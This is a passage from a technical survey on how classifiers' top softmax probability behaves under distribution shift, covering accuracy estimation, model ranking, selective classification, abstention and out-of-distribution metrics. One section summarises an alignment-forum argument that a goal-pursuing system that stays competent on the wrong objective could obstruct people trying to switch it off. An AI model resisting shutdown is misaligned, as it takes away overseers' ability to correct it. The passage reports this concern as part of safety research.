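Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, tested the version that subtracts the fall in top probability from the classifier's original accuracy, since an engineer may have no labelled shifted data to fit a regression. The resulting accuracy estimate was off by 2.7 points on distorted CIFAR-10 images, but by 61.4 points for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

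They also tested average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose top probability is above a threshold. If a classifier mislabels 10% of its validation images, ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of all the validation images fall below it. If 60% of the new images are above the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

Roschewitz and Glocker add a distance check. For each new image, they average the distances to its 25 nearest training images, measured between the features that reach the last layer. If this average is larger than for 99% of the validation images, they count the prediction as wrong, however high its top probability. If a quarter of the images above the threshold fail the check, the estimate drops from 60% to 45%. The errors, in percentage points, were:

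| Training and new data | Subtract the fall | ATC | ATC with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted copies | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 19.3 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits, house numbers | 61.4 | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Photographs, other artistic styles | 55.4 | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9.1 |

Across all tasks, the distance check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30%. The large gain on house numbers suggests that many of the images the classifier got wrong despite a high top probability were recognisably far from the training data. The check increased ATC's error on the wildlife photographs, which Roschewitz and Glocker attribute to a validation set that lacked some of the classes.

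The check treats every distant image as an error, so it underestimates the accuracy of classifiers that handle unfamiliar images well. Roschewitz and Glocker consider this safer than an overestimate, because a low estimate leads someone to audit the system, while a high one may lead people to rely on it.

### Choosing between models

An engineer with several models may want to know which will be most accurate on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten predictors of accuracy, including the difference of confidences, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their actual accuracy. The correlation is 1 if the predictor orders the models correctly and −1 if it reverses the order. For the difference of confidences, a positive correlation means models whose confidence fell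 less were usually more accurate.

The correlation was 0.96 on a replica of the ImageNet test set and 0.88 on distorted CIFAR-10 images, but 0.34 on ImageNet classes in other artistic styles and −0.51 on tissue images from a new hospital. It averaged only 0.26 over the 29 datasets, compared with 0.68 for ATC. The fall is therefore a much better guide to changes in one model's accuracy than to differences in accuracy between models. One likely reason is that different models start from different levels of confidence.

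Yu and colleagues included three datasets with strong spurious correlations, and tested the models on a group from each for which the spurious correlation doesn't hold: waterbirds photographed on land, men with blond hair, and women with an illness visible on a chest X-ray. On each group, at most one of the ten predictors had a correlation above 0.7. The difference of confidences had correlations of 0.83 for the birds, 0.37 for the blond men and −0.75 for the X-rays.

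Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the networks being confidently wrong. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so a network may use sex to judge hair colour and confidently classify a blond man as not blond. To check whether the failure came merely from testing on one class at a time, they also tested single classes from a dataset of seven classes in different artistic styles, which has no strong spurious correlation. There, the difference of confidences reached correlations between 0.67 and 0.83. This result fits their explanation, although the datasets differ in other ways too and there were only 180 blond men.

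Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, ranked models by the MMC on the new data, without subtracting anything. Their ImageNet test included 173 ordinary classifiers and 89 image-text models. The table shows the average rank correlations with accuracy:

| Models and new data | Held-out accuracy | MMC | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, six shifted sets | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
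| CIFAR-10, three shifted sets | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 photographs only | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The MMC was the better predictor for the ImageNet models, where image-text models did not follow the usual linear relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy. It was almost useless on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs.

One weakness of the MMC is that a model can get a high value by giving the same confident answer to everything. SoftmaxCorr, the measure that Tu and colleagues propose, also requires variety. If $P$ is a table with one row of class probabilities for each of $N$ images, they calculate

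$$C = \frac{P^\top P}{N}, \qquad \text{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} R_{ij}}{\|C\| \, \|R\|}$$

where $R$ has the expected share of each class on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a model that is certain of "cat" for every image scores 0.71. So does a model that gives both classes a probability of one half every time. A model that is certain of "cat" for half the images and of "dog" for the other half scores 1, even if it has them all the wrong way round.

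Greater confidence raises a model's score on both the MMC and SoftmaxCorr. This is reasonable if the new images have right answers, as sketches and blurred photographs do. On images of static, which have no right answer, the same scores would favour the most overconfident models.

### Accepting some predictions and rejecting others

The average top probability can fall by the right amount without showing which predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier gives every sketch a top probability of 0.6 and labels 60% of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated on the sketches, and its MMC equals its accuracy. But the top probability can't separate correct predictions from wrong ones, because it is the same for every sketch.

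Selective classification lets a classifier withhold some of its answers. An engineer chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the system accepts a prediction only if its top probability $c(x)$ is at least $\tau$. The coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and the selective risk is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) \ge \tau] \qquad\qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \, \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

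Here $e_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers average the risk over all levels of coverage, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For example, if only the third most confident of four predictions is wrong, accepting one, two, three and then all four gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If only the least confident prediction were wrong, the average would be 0.063, although accuracy is 75% in both cases.

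Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the top probability for this task. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four fields that had mostly tested them separately. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers held-out images, distortions, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes. No method from the literature beat simple softmax scores across this range. These scores were the top probability and a version of it averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Methods designed to detect OOD inputs did better only on new classes, mainly when these were very different from the training classes.

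Even so, the top probability let many errors through under shift. The table gives its AURC as a percentage, the average error rate among accepted predictions:

| Task and shift | Convolutional network, held-out | Shifted | Vision transformer, held-out | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, unfamiliar subclasses | 0.8% | 17.5% | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 1.0% | 14.3% | <0.1% | 6.3% |
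| CIFAR-10, distortions | 0.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Part of the increase comes from the classifiers making more errors under shift, so the increase doesn't measure only how badly the top probability ranks those errors.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can erase the differences in confidence between a very confident network's predictions. At the usual 32-bit precision, about 82% of the vision transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 were rounded to exactly 1. With 64 bits, the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones rose from 0.859 to 0.949.

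### Where other signals help

In newer comparisons on familiar images, too, other scores rarely detect errors better than the top probability. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained one CIFAR-10 network and compared ways to detect its errors. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.923, and the distance between an image's features and the centre of its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. Combining both with entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, gave 0.881, so adding the other measures to the top probability made detection worse.

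Gogulapati also chose thresholds to give a statistical guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With an entropy threshold set using 1,000 labelled images, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images and mislabelled 2.05% of those. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution, so it no longer holds when the inputs shift.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On unaltered images, this test detected errors less well than the top probability in every family of models they tried. For a group of pretrained convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. They proved that altering the image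 can change the predicted label only if the gap between the two largest logits is small compared with how much the logits change. The ordinary output already contains that gap, so the test often adds little information.

Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the probabilities. It separated ordinary images from images altered by an attacker with an AUROC of 0.83. The top probability had an AUROC of only 0.37 because it was usually higher for the altered images. Consistency also helped with noisy photographs, but a detector tuned on noise did not work on other kinds of shift.

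In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), Shin and Kim explain why some feature-based signals help and others add nothing. Many feature-based scores mainly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which the top probability already reflects. This could be why distance from the class centre did not help Gogulapati's network. However, some changes in the features have no effect on the last layer's output, so the top probability does not reflect them. Shin and Kim measure how typical this part of the features is for the predicted class. Adding this signal matched or improved error ranking in 382 of 385 comparisons, with the largest gains on natural shifts.

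### When the ranking breaks down

Abstaining raises accuracy only if the rejected predictions are less accurate than average. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly and abstains on the 100 with the lowest top probability. If 40 of those 100 predictions are right, accuracy on the remaining 900 rises from 70% to 73.3%. If 70 are right, it stays at 70%, and if 80 are right, it drops to 68.9%.

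*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this kind of failure in models for satellite images. On unaltered images, more confident predictions were more often right. As distortion increased, the benefit of rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, rejecting them made results worse.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. The gap between them widened as the test data shifted further from the training data, both on artificial two-class data and on tissue images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but did not close the gap, because it makes the classifier less certain overall without doing much to rank wrong predictions below right ones. Deep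 ensembles improved the ranking, because averaging several networks can lower the top probability of one image more than that of another.

### Turning a probability into a decision

Whether to answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the predicted class is right, the expected reward for answering is

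$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-4) = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8, so the system should answer above 0.8 and abstain below it. If abstaining lost 0.2 points, perhaps to account for a doctor's time, the threshold would be 0.76.

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. The cat photograph has a top probability of 0.844, which gives answering an expected reward of 0.22, so the system should answer. Halving the logits lowers the top probability to 0.629, and the system then abstains. If predictions with a stated probability of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the system will answer and lose an average of 1 point on each of them.

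Kang and colleagues used these rewards to test whether reversion to the optimal constant solution (OCS) could make a network cautious automatically. They trained one network to predict the reward for choosing each class and for abstaining, and had it take the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right a tenth of the time:

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 9 \times (-4)}{10} = -3.5$$

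The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain. They compared this network with a standard classifier that always chose its most probable class.

On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

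The standard classifier's probabilities also moved towards the OCS under shift, but this did not change its behaviour. If the probabilities for cat, dog and horse fall from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the most probable class is still cat. That answer has a 35% chance of being right, so it loses 2.25 points on average. Abstaining is never the correct label in ordinary training, so a classifier does not learn to choose it, and someone has to add a rule such as the threshold of 0.8.

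The experiment also included an "oracle", an ordinary classifier with such a threshold. Kang and colleagues calibrated it with labelled examples of the shifted images, which an engineer would not normally have. It abstained more as the shift grew and gave an upper limit on the reward. They did not test an ordinary classifier with a threshold and calibration based only on familiar images, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting rewards is better than this simpler method. They say their method probably isn't the best available.

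Reversion leads to caution only if abstaining is the best action for someone who can't see the input. If 90% of the training photographs show cats, always answering "cat" earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points, which is better than abstaining. A reward-predicting network that reverts to its OCS will therefore answer "cat" when given static. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.8 will do the same if its top probability falls only to 0.9, the share of cats.

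### Confusion or competence at the wrong task

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that among trained systems that pursue goals, one that becomes confused in new situations may be preferable to one that remains competent. The post distinguishes failures of a system's abilities from failures of its objective, either of which can occur away from the training data. Suppose a cleaning robot was trained in rooms where the only paper was rubbish. In an office, it might bump into the furniture, which is a failure of ability. Or it might efficiently collect and shred important documents because it learned to remove paper rather than rubbish, which is a failure of objective.

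Mikulik considers a failure of the objective generally more dangerous than a failure of abilities. A system that keeps its abilities can do more damage, and a sufficiently capable one might obstruct people who try to switch it off. Robust abilities are therefore desirable only if the objective is equally robust, and it would be better for some systems to become totally confused in a new situation.

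The post does not discuss top probabilities, but an even spread over classes or actions could be a sign of confusion. Applying the argument to classifiers requires a way to tell the two failures apart, and Mikulik acknowledges that there is no obvious way to measure either kind of robustness. If a classifier calls a cow on sand a camel, one could say that it can't recognise cows, or that it has learned the wrong task, sorting images by background, and does it very well.

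The argument also holds only if an uncertain system does little harm. A robot that stops when its action probabilities are nearly equal may be safe, but a car that picks a steering direction at random is not. The benefit depends on having a rule that selects a safe action when the system is uncertain, as it did for the standard classifier in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

Finally, the top probability may not fall when the system has learned the wrong thing. A network that uses sex to predict hair colour can assign a high probability to "not blond" for a blond man, because sex predicted hair colour well in training. A threshold on the top probability would not catch this mistake.

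## When is a larger fall the wrong thing to reward?

A classifier's top probability should fall on inputs that contain no evidence for any class. But an engineer can also make the fall larger by changing the scale of the logits, or by lowering the classifier's confidence on images it can classify correctly. Whether to reward a larger fall depends on what caused it and which inputs it occurred on.

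### A classifier that is never sure

Suppose a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every input. Its MMC on static is 0.1, the lowest and therefore best possible result, even though the model has learned nothing. Its MMC on familiar photographs is also 0.1, so its fall is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. This is a good reason to measure the fall and not just the MMC on far inputs.

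If the ten classes are equally common, this model is well calibrated, because it gives each class a probability of 10% and any class it picks is right 10% of the time. Its failure shows up in its accuracy, which is only 10%, rather than in its calibration.

A useless model can have a large fall. If a ten-class model gives a random class a probability of 0.99 on every photograph and gives every class 0.1 on static, its fall is 0.89, but its accuracy is 10% and its calibration error on photographs is 0.89. A fall therefore means little unless the classifier is also accurate and calibrated on familiar inputs.

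Research on adversarial attacks has a similar problem. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, points out that some measures credit a classifier for either labelling an altered image correctly or rejecting it. A classifier can then score well by rejecting most altered images, even if people can't see the alterations.

### The same predictions at three temperatures

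Take a ten-class classifier whose top logit is 4 on familiar inputs and 2 on unfamiliar ones, with all the other logits at 0. Dividing the logits by different temperatures gives these results:

| Temperature | Top probability, familiar | Top probability, unfamiliar | Fall | Share of the way to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.858 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.451 | 0.41 | 54% |
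| 2 | 0.451 | 0.232 | 0.22 | 62% |

An engineer could nearly triple the fall by raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1, without retraining the classifier. The predictions are the same at every temperature, and the AUROC is always 1. Dividing the fall by its largest possible value doesn't solve the problem, because the result also changes with temperature.

Labelled held-out data can determine the right temperature. If the classifier labels 86% of familiar inputs correctly, only a temperature of about 1 makes it calibrated, and its top probability falls by 0.41 on far inputs. If it labels 45% correctly, the calibrated temperature is about 2 and the fall is 0.22. The engineer has to fix the temperature before looking at any far inputs, because otherwise they could choose whichever value gives the largest fall.

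The calibrated temperature may not be the best one for a filter. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) explains why very high temperatures can separate familiar from unfamiliar images better. When the temperature $T$ is high, the top probability is approximately

$$c(x) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

where $U_1$ is the average lead of the top logit over the others and $U_2$ is the average of the squared leads. Familiar images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their top probability, but also a larger $U_2$, which lowers it. A high temperature makes the $U_2$ term negligible. Beyond that point, raising it further no longer improves the separation.

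In the ten-class example, a temperature of 1,000 gives top probabilities of 0.10036 and 0.10018. The fall is only 0.0002, but a filter could still separate the two groups perfectly.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives an example in which one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. The effect on AUROC is usually small. In the OpenOOD tests by Zhang and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of an ImageNet network from 0.760 to 0.771 on the near group and from 0.852 to 0.876 on the far group.

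AUROC avoids most of the temperature problem, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, therefore propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For every threshold between 0 and 1, they calculate the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags and the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses. Plotting each share against the threshold gives two curves, and AUTC is the average of the areas under them.

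If the detector's score is one minus the top probability, the area under the first curve is the average score of familiar inputs, and the area under the second is one minus the average score of unfamiliar inputs. The measure therefore simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - \text{fall}}{2}$$

A lower AUTC is better, so in this case it ranks classifiers exactly as the fall does and has the same weakness. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC. They also warn that AUTC rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which may conflict with calibration.

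### Sketches that deserve a high top probability

Tian and colleagues write that confidence should be low under distribution shift, but for sketches of familiar classes this rule would penalise a classifier for generalising well. Suppose two calibrated classifiers both have an MMC of 0.95 on photographs. On sketches, the first is 90% accurate with an MMC of 0.90, and the second is 50% accurate with an MMC of 0.50. MMC falls by 0.05 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so rewarding the larger fall would favour the less accurate classifier.

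*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises how detection benchmarks treat shifted images of known classes. Some leave these images out, and others count them as out-of-distribution, which contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data.

The top probability does not distinguish well between an unfamiliar style and an unfamiliar class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested this in *ImageNet-OOD* with 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose photographs similar in style to ImageNet's and removed classes that people might confuse with the original ones. Averaged over 13 networks, the top probability separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from the new ones with an AUROC of 0.798. When sketches of known classes replaced the ordinary photographs, the AUROC was 0.464, so a sketch of a known class got a lower top probability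 than a photograph of an unknown class slightly more often than not.

However, the networks misclassified many of the sketches, and a low top probability is appropriate when a network is wrong. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used the top probability to separate correctly classified sketches from both misclassified sketches and images of new classes, the AUROC rose to 0.768.

The best answer to this objection is to use different standards for different inputs. If a shifted input still has a right label, the top probability should match the chance that the prediction is right, which may be high. If an input gives no grounds for choosing any class, the top probability should be near its lowest possible value.

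It may be hard to train one network to meet both standards. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a lower limit on the average cross-entropy for shifted images of known classes:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{shifted}} \ge C - \sqrt{2 \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[L - \log K]} - 2d$$

Here $L$ is the outlier-exposure penalty on images of new classes. It equals $\log K$ when the probabilities are even, so training the network to give even probabilities on these images raises the lower limit on the loss. $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the kind of network, and $d$ measures how differently two networks can behave on shifted images and new classes.

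For far inputs, the distance $d$ could be large, which would make the limit too weak to mean much. Two networks could, for example, give completely different predictions for noisy photographs but the same predictions for static. Zhang, Feng and colleagues expect $d$ to be small because some new classes closely resemble known ones. Their theorem is therefore a stronger argument against forcing low confidence on a wolf than on static. The theorem also concerns loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same.

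Their experiments do show accuracy falling. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with small versions of ImageNet photographs as outliers, then tested them on CIFAR-10 images with added noise:

| Training | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on noisy images | Unfamiliar images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

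Held-out accuracy does not reflect the 15-point loss on noisy images. The size of the loss depends on the weight of the penalty. In a separate test, even a very small weight reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed, from 35.2% to 8.4%, but raised errors on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight 1,000 times larger raised errors to 18.5% but lowered the share that passed only to 5.6%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy on noisy images, but it improved detection only slightly.

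Decoupled uncertainty learning, proposed by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, avoids the loss by scoring unfamiliarity separately. The network predicts a distribution of possible class probabilities. For one picture, nearly all the possible values for cat might lie close to 0.8, while for another they might be scattered between 0 and 1 but still average 0.8. The top probability is 0.8 for both, but the wide scatter marks the second as unfamiliar. Training increases the scatter on outliers while keeping the average probabilities close to what they were. The method can therefore detect unfamiliar images without any extra fall in top probability, so judging it by the fall would miss its main benefit.

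### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues object to any use of the top probability as a sign of unfamiliarity. It reflects how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to choose, not whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier can be unsure about an input from that distribution and sure about one from outside it.

A familiar input can have more than one suitable label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such pictures in ImageNet. Networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet pictures, and uncertainty scores separated them from pictures of new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

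An unfamiliar input can also seem to have a clear label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet networks were as confident about pictures of stripes as about familiar photographs.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models on images of new classes, textures, and plants and animals. With a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass, an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones passed. In a language test, a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another let through 95.6% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of those high top probabilities may have been justified.

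They then examined several proposed remedies. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but not handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images by more than 10%. An extra class for unfamiliar inputs worked only when the training outliers resembled the test images. For example, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

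Averaging over uncertain weights became less useful as the training set grew, because more data left less uncertainty about the weights. With enough familiar data, its top probabilities became almost the same as an ordinary network's. Adding familiar data can therefore make this method worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

Larger models did better, but progress was slow. On ImageNet-OOD, 83.2% of new-class images passed with a small ResNet-18, and 56.2% passed with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on web images. To see whether a better score could solve the problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's inner features, using labelled examples of familiar and new images. The largest model's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. They call this shortfall irreducible error, though a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

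Part of the objection applies to filters but not to using the fall as a criterion. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse, splitting the probability between them is correct, wherever the photograph came from. The confident answers on stripes and dogs are failures, but measuring the top probability on those images would reveal them, while measuring accuracy would not.

A classifier's top probability can be 0.5 for an ambiguous scan or for a scan from an unsupported machine, so a doctor can't tell from that number alone which problem they have. They might want a second opinion on an ambiguous scan, but would want to know if the machine was unsupported. Li and colleagues therefore advise engineers to decide whether they want a model to generalise to a shift or to detect it. Engineers often design networks to give the same answer when an object moves or the lighting changes, so they shouldn't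 expect that answer to reveal such a change.

### Which inputs count as far

Even with a fixed temperature, the evaluator has to choose the far inputs, and the training data may not determine which ones to use. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually between −3 and 3. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive. An input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ is extremely far from the training data, but the best rule ignores $x_2$ and gives a confident answer. That confidence is justified if the same rule still holds there, but the training data doesn't show whether it does.

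Different measures of distance can also disagree about the same input. Li and colleagues consider points with many coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. With 10,000 coordinates, nearly every point lies about 100 from the origin, so the origin looks very unusual by that measure. But the average of its coordinates is 0, which is typical.

Spratling argues that distance from the training images doesn't matter for a classifier's task. Two views of one object can have very different pixels, while an image altered to fool the classifier can be almost identical to the original. A good classifier should recognise known objects and reject unknown ones, regardless of how unusual they look. This is a strong argument against rewarding a fall in proportion to distance, but a weaker one against testing on static or blank images, which clearly contain no known object.

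A score can also react to image quality regardless of what the network has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested seven detection scores on networks with random weights, for which no image is familiar. Blurred images still tended to score as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. An evaluator can run the same test on an untrained copy of a network and be suspicious of any fall that also appears in that copy.

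An average fall can also hide individual inputs on which the classifier stays highly confident. A search found such inputs for Hein and colleagues' network trained on plain noise, so an evaluator should also report a worst-case result.

### Measures to report together

An evaluator can answer most of these objections by reporting several measures at once. The first step is to choose the temperature using labelled held-out data, and to keep it fixed for every later test. The evaluator can then report accuracy and calibration on held-out inputs, the same two measures on labelled shifts, and the average and worst-case top probability on far inputs. Here are four imaginary classifiers with ten equally common classes:

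| | Constant | Ordinary | Overcautious | Desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out photographs | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MMC on held-out photographs | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on sketches | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MMC on sketches | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| MMC on static | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| MMC on static after a search | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

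The overcautious classifier has the largest fall on both sketches and static, but it gives low top probabilities to many sketches that it labels correctly, and a search can still find inputs that fool it. The constant classifier has the best results on static but the worst accuracy. A real report would also include calibration errors, because the MMC can match accuracy even when individual probabilities are too high or too low.

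Spratling's assessment also combines several kinds of data, but uses a single measure. The test images are unaltered, distorted, adversarially attacked, from new classes, or unrecognisable, such as random blobs, random pixels and photographs with their pixels shuffled. For each network, Spratling sets one threshold on the top probability so that 95% or 99% of the correctly labelled, unaltered images are accepted, then applies it to all five kinds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend a single threshold, because nobody can adjust it for unfamiliar inputs that haven't arrived yet.

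The measure, called detection accuracy rate, is the share of images that the system handles correctly. For a known class, this means accepting a correct label or rejecting a wrong one. For a new class or an unrecognisable image, it means rejection. Spratling adapted the measure from earlier work and averages it over the five kinds of data, so that adding more test sets of one kind doesn't give that kind more weight. With the 95% threshold, 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks had these results, in per cent:

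| Training | Unaltered | Distorted | Attacked | New classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Added noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| Mixing with fractals (PixMix) | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |
| Blending photographs (RegMixup) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 |

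Every training method did badly on at least one kind of data. Adversarial training, for example, was best against attacks but worst on unrecognisable images. Using a network with about 17 times as many parameters improved most of the averages but left every method with a serious weakness. On handwritten digits, simply adding noise gave the best average for both networks that Spratling tested.

The single threshold also showed failures that had looked minor by AUROC. The ordinary network's AUROC was between 0.876 and 0.955 on the four kinds of unrecognisable image, but with a threshold that accepted 99% of correctly labelled, unaltered images, the network rejected only 26.6% of the unrecognisable ones.

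The results for attacked images depended heavily on the attack software. One published network handled 84.9% of them correctly when Spratling used one implementation of an attack, but 26.1% when he used another implementation of the same attack. A worst-case top probability can also depend on the search that found it, so an evaluator should describe that search.

Detection accuracy rate avoids some problems with using the fall in top probability. A constant classifier scores badly, because any threshold that accepts its correct answers also accepts everything else. Changing the temperature has little effect, since the threshold moves with the scores. But the measure doesn't check calibration, so, like AUROC, it can be perfect on static images even when they all get a top probability of 0.97.

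Spratling's measure also gives equal credit for recognising an image and for rejecting a mistake. A classifier that mislabels every sketch and rejects them all would score 100%, the same as one that labels every sketch correctly and accepts them all. The measure is useful for comparing complete systems that can reject inputs, but explaining a system's score still requires separate figures for accuracy, calibration and top probability.
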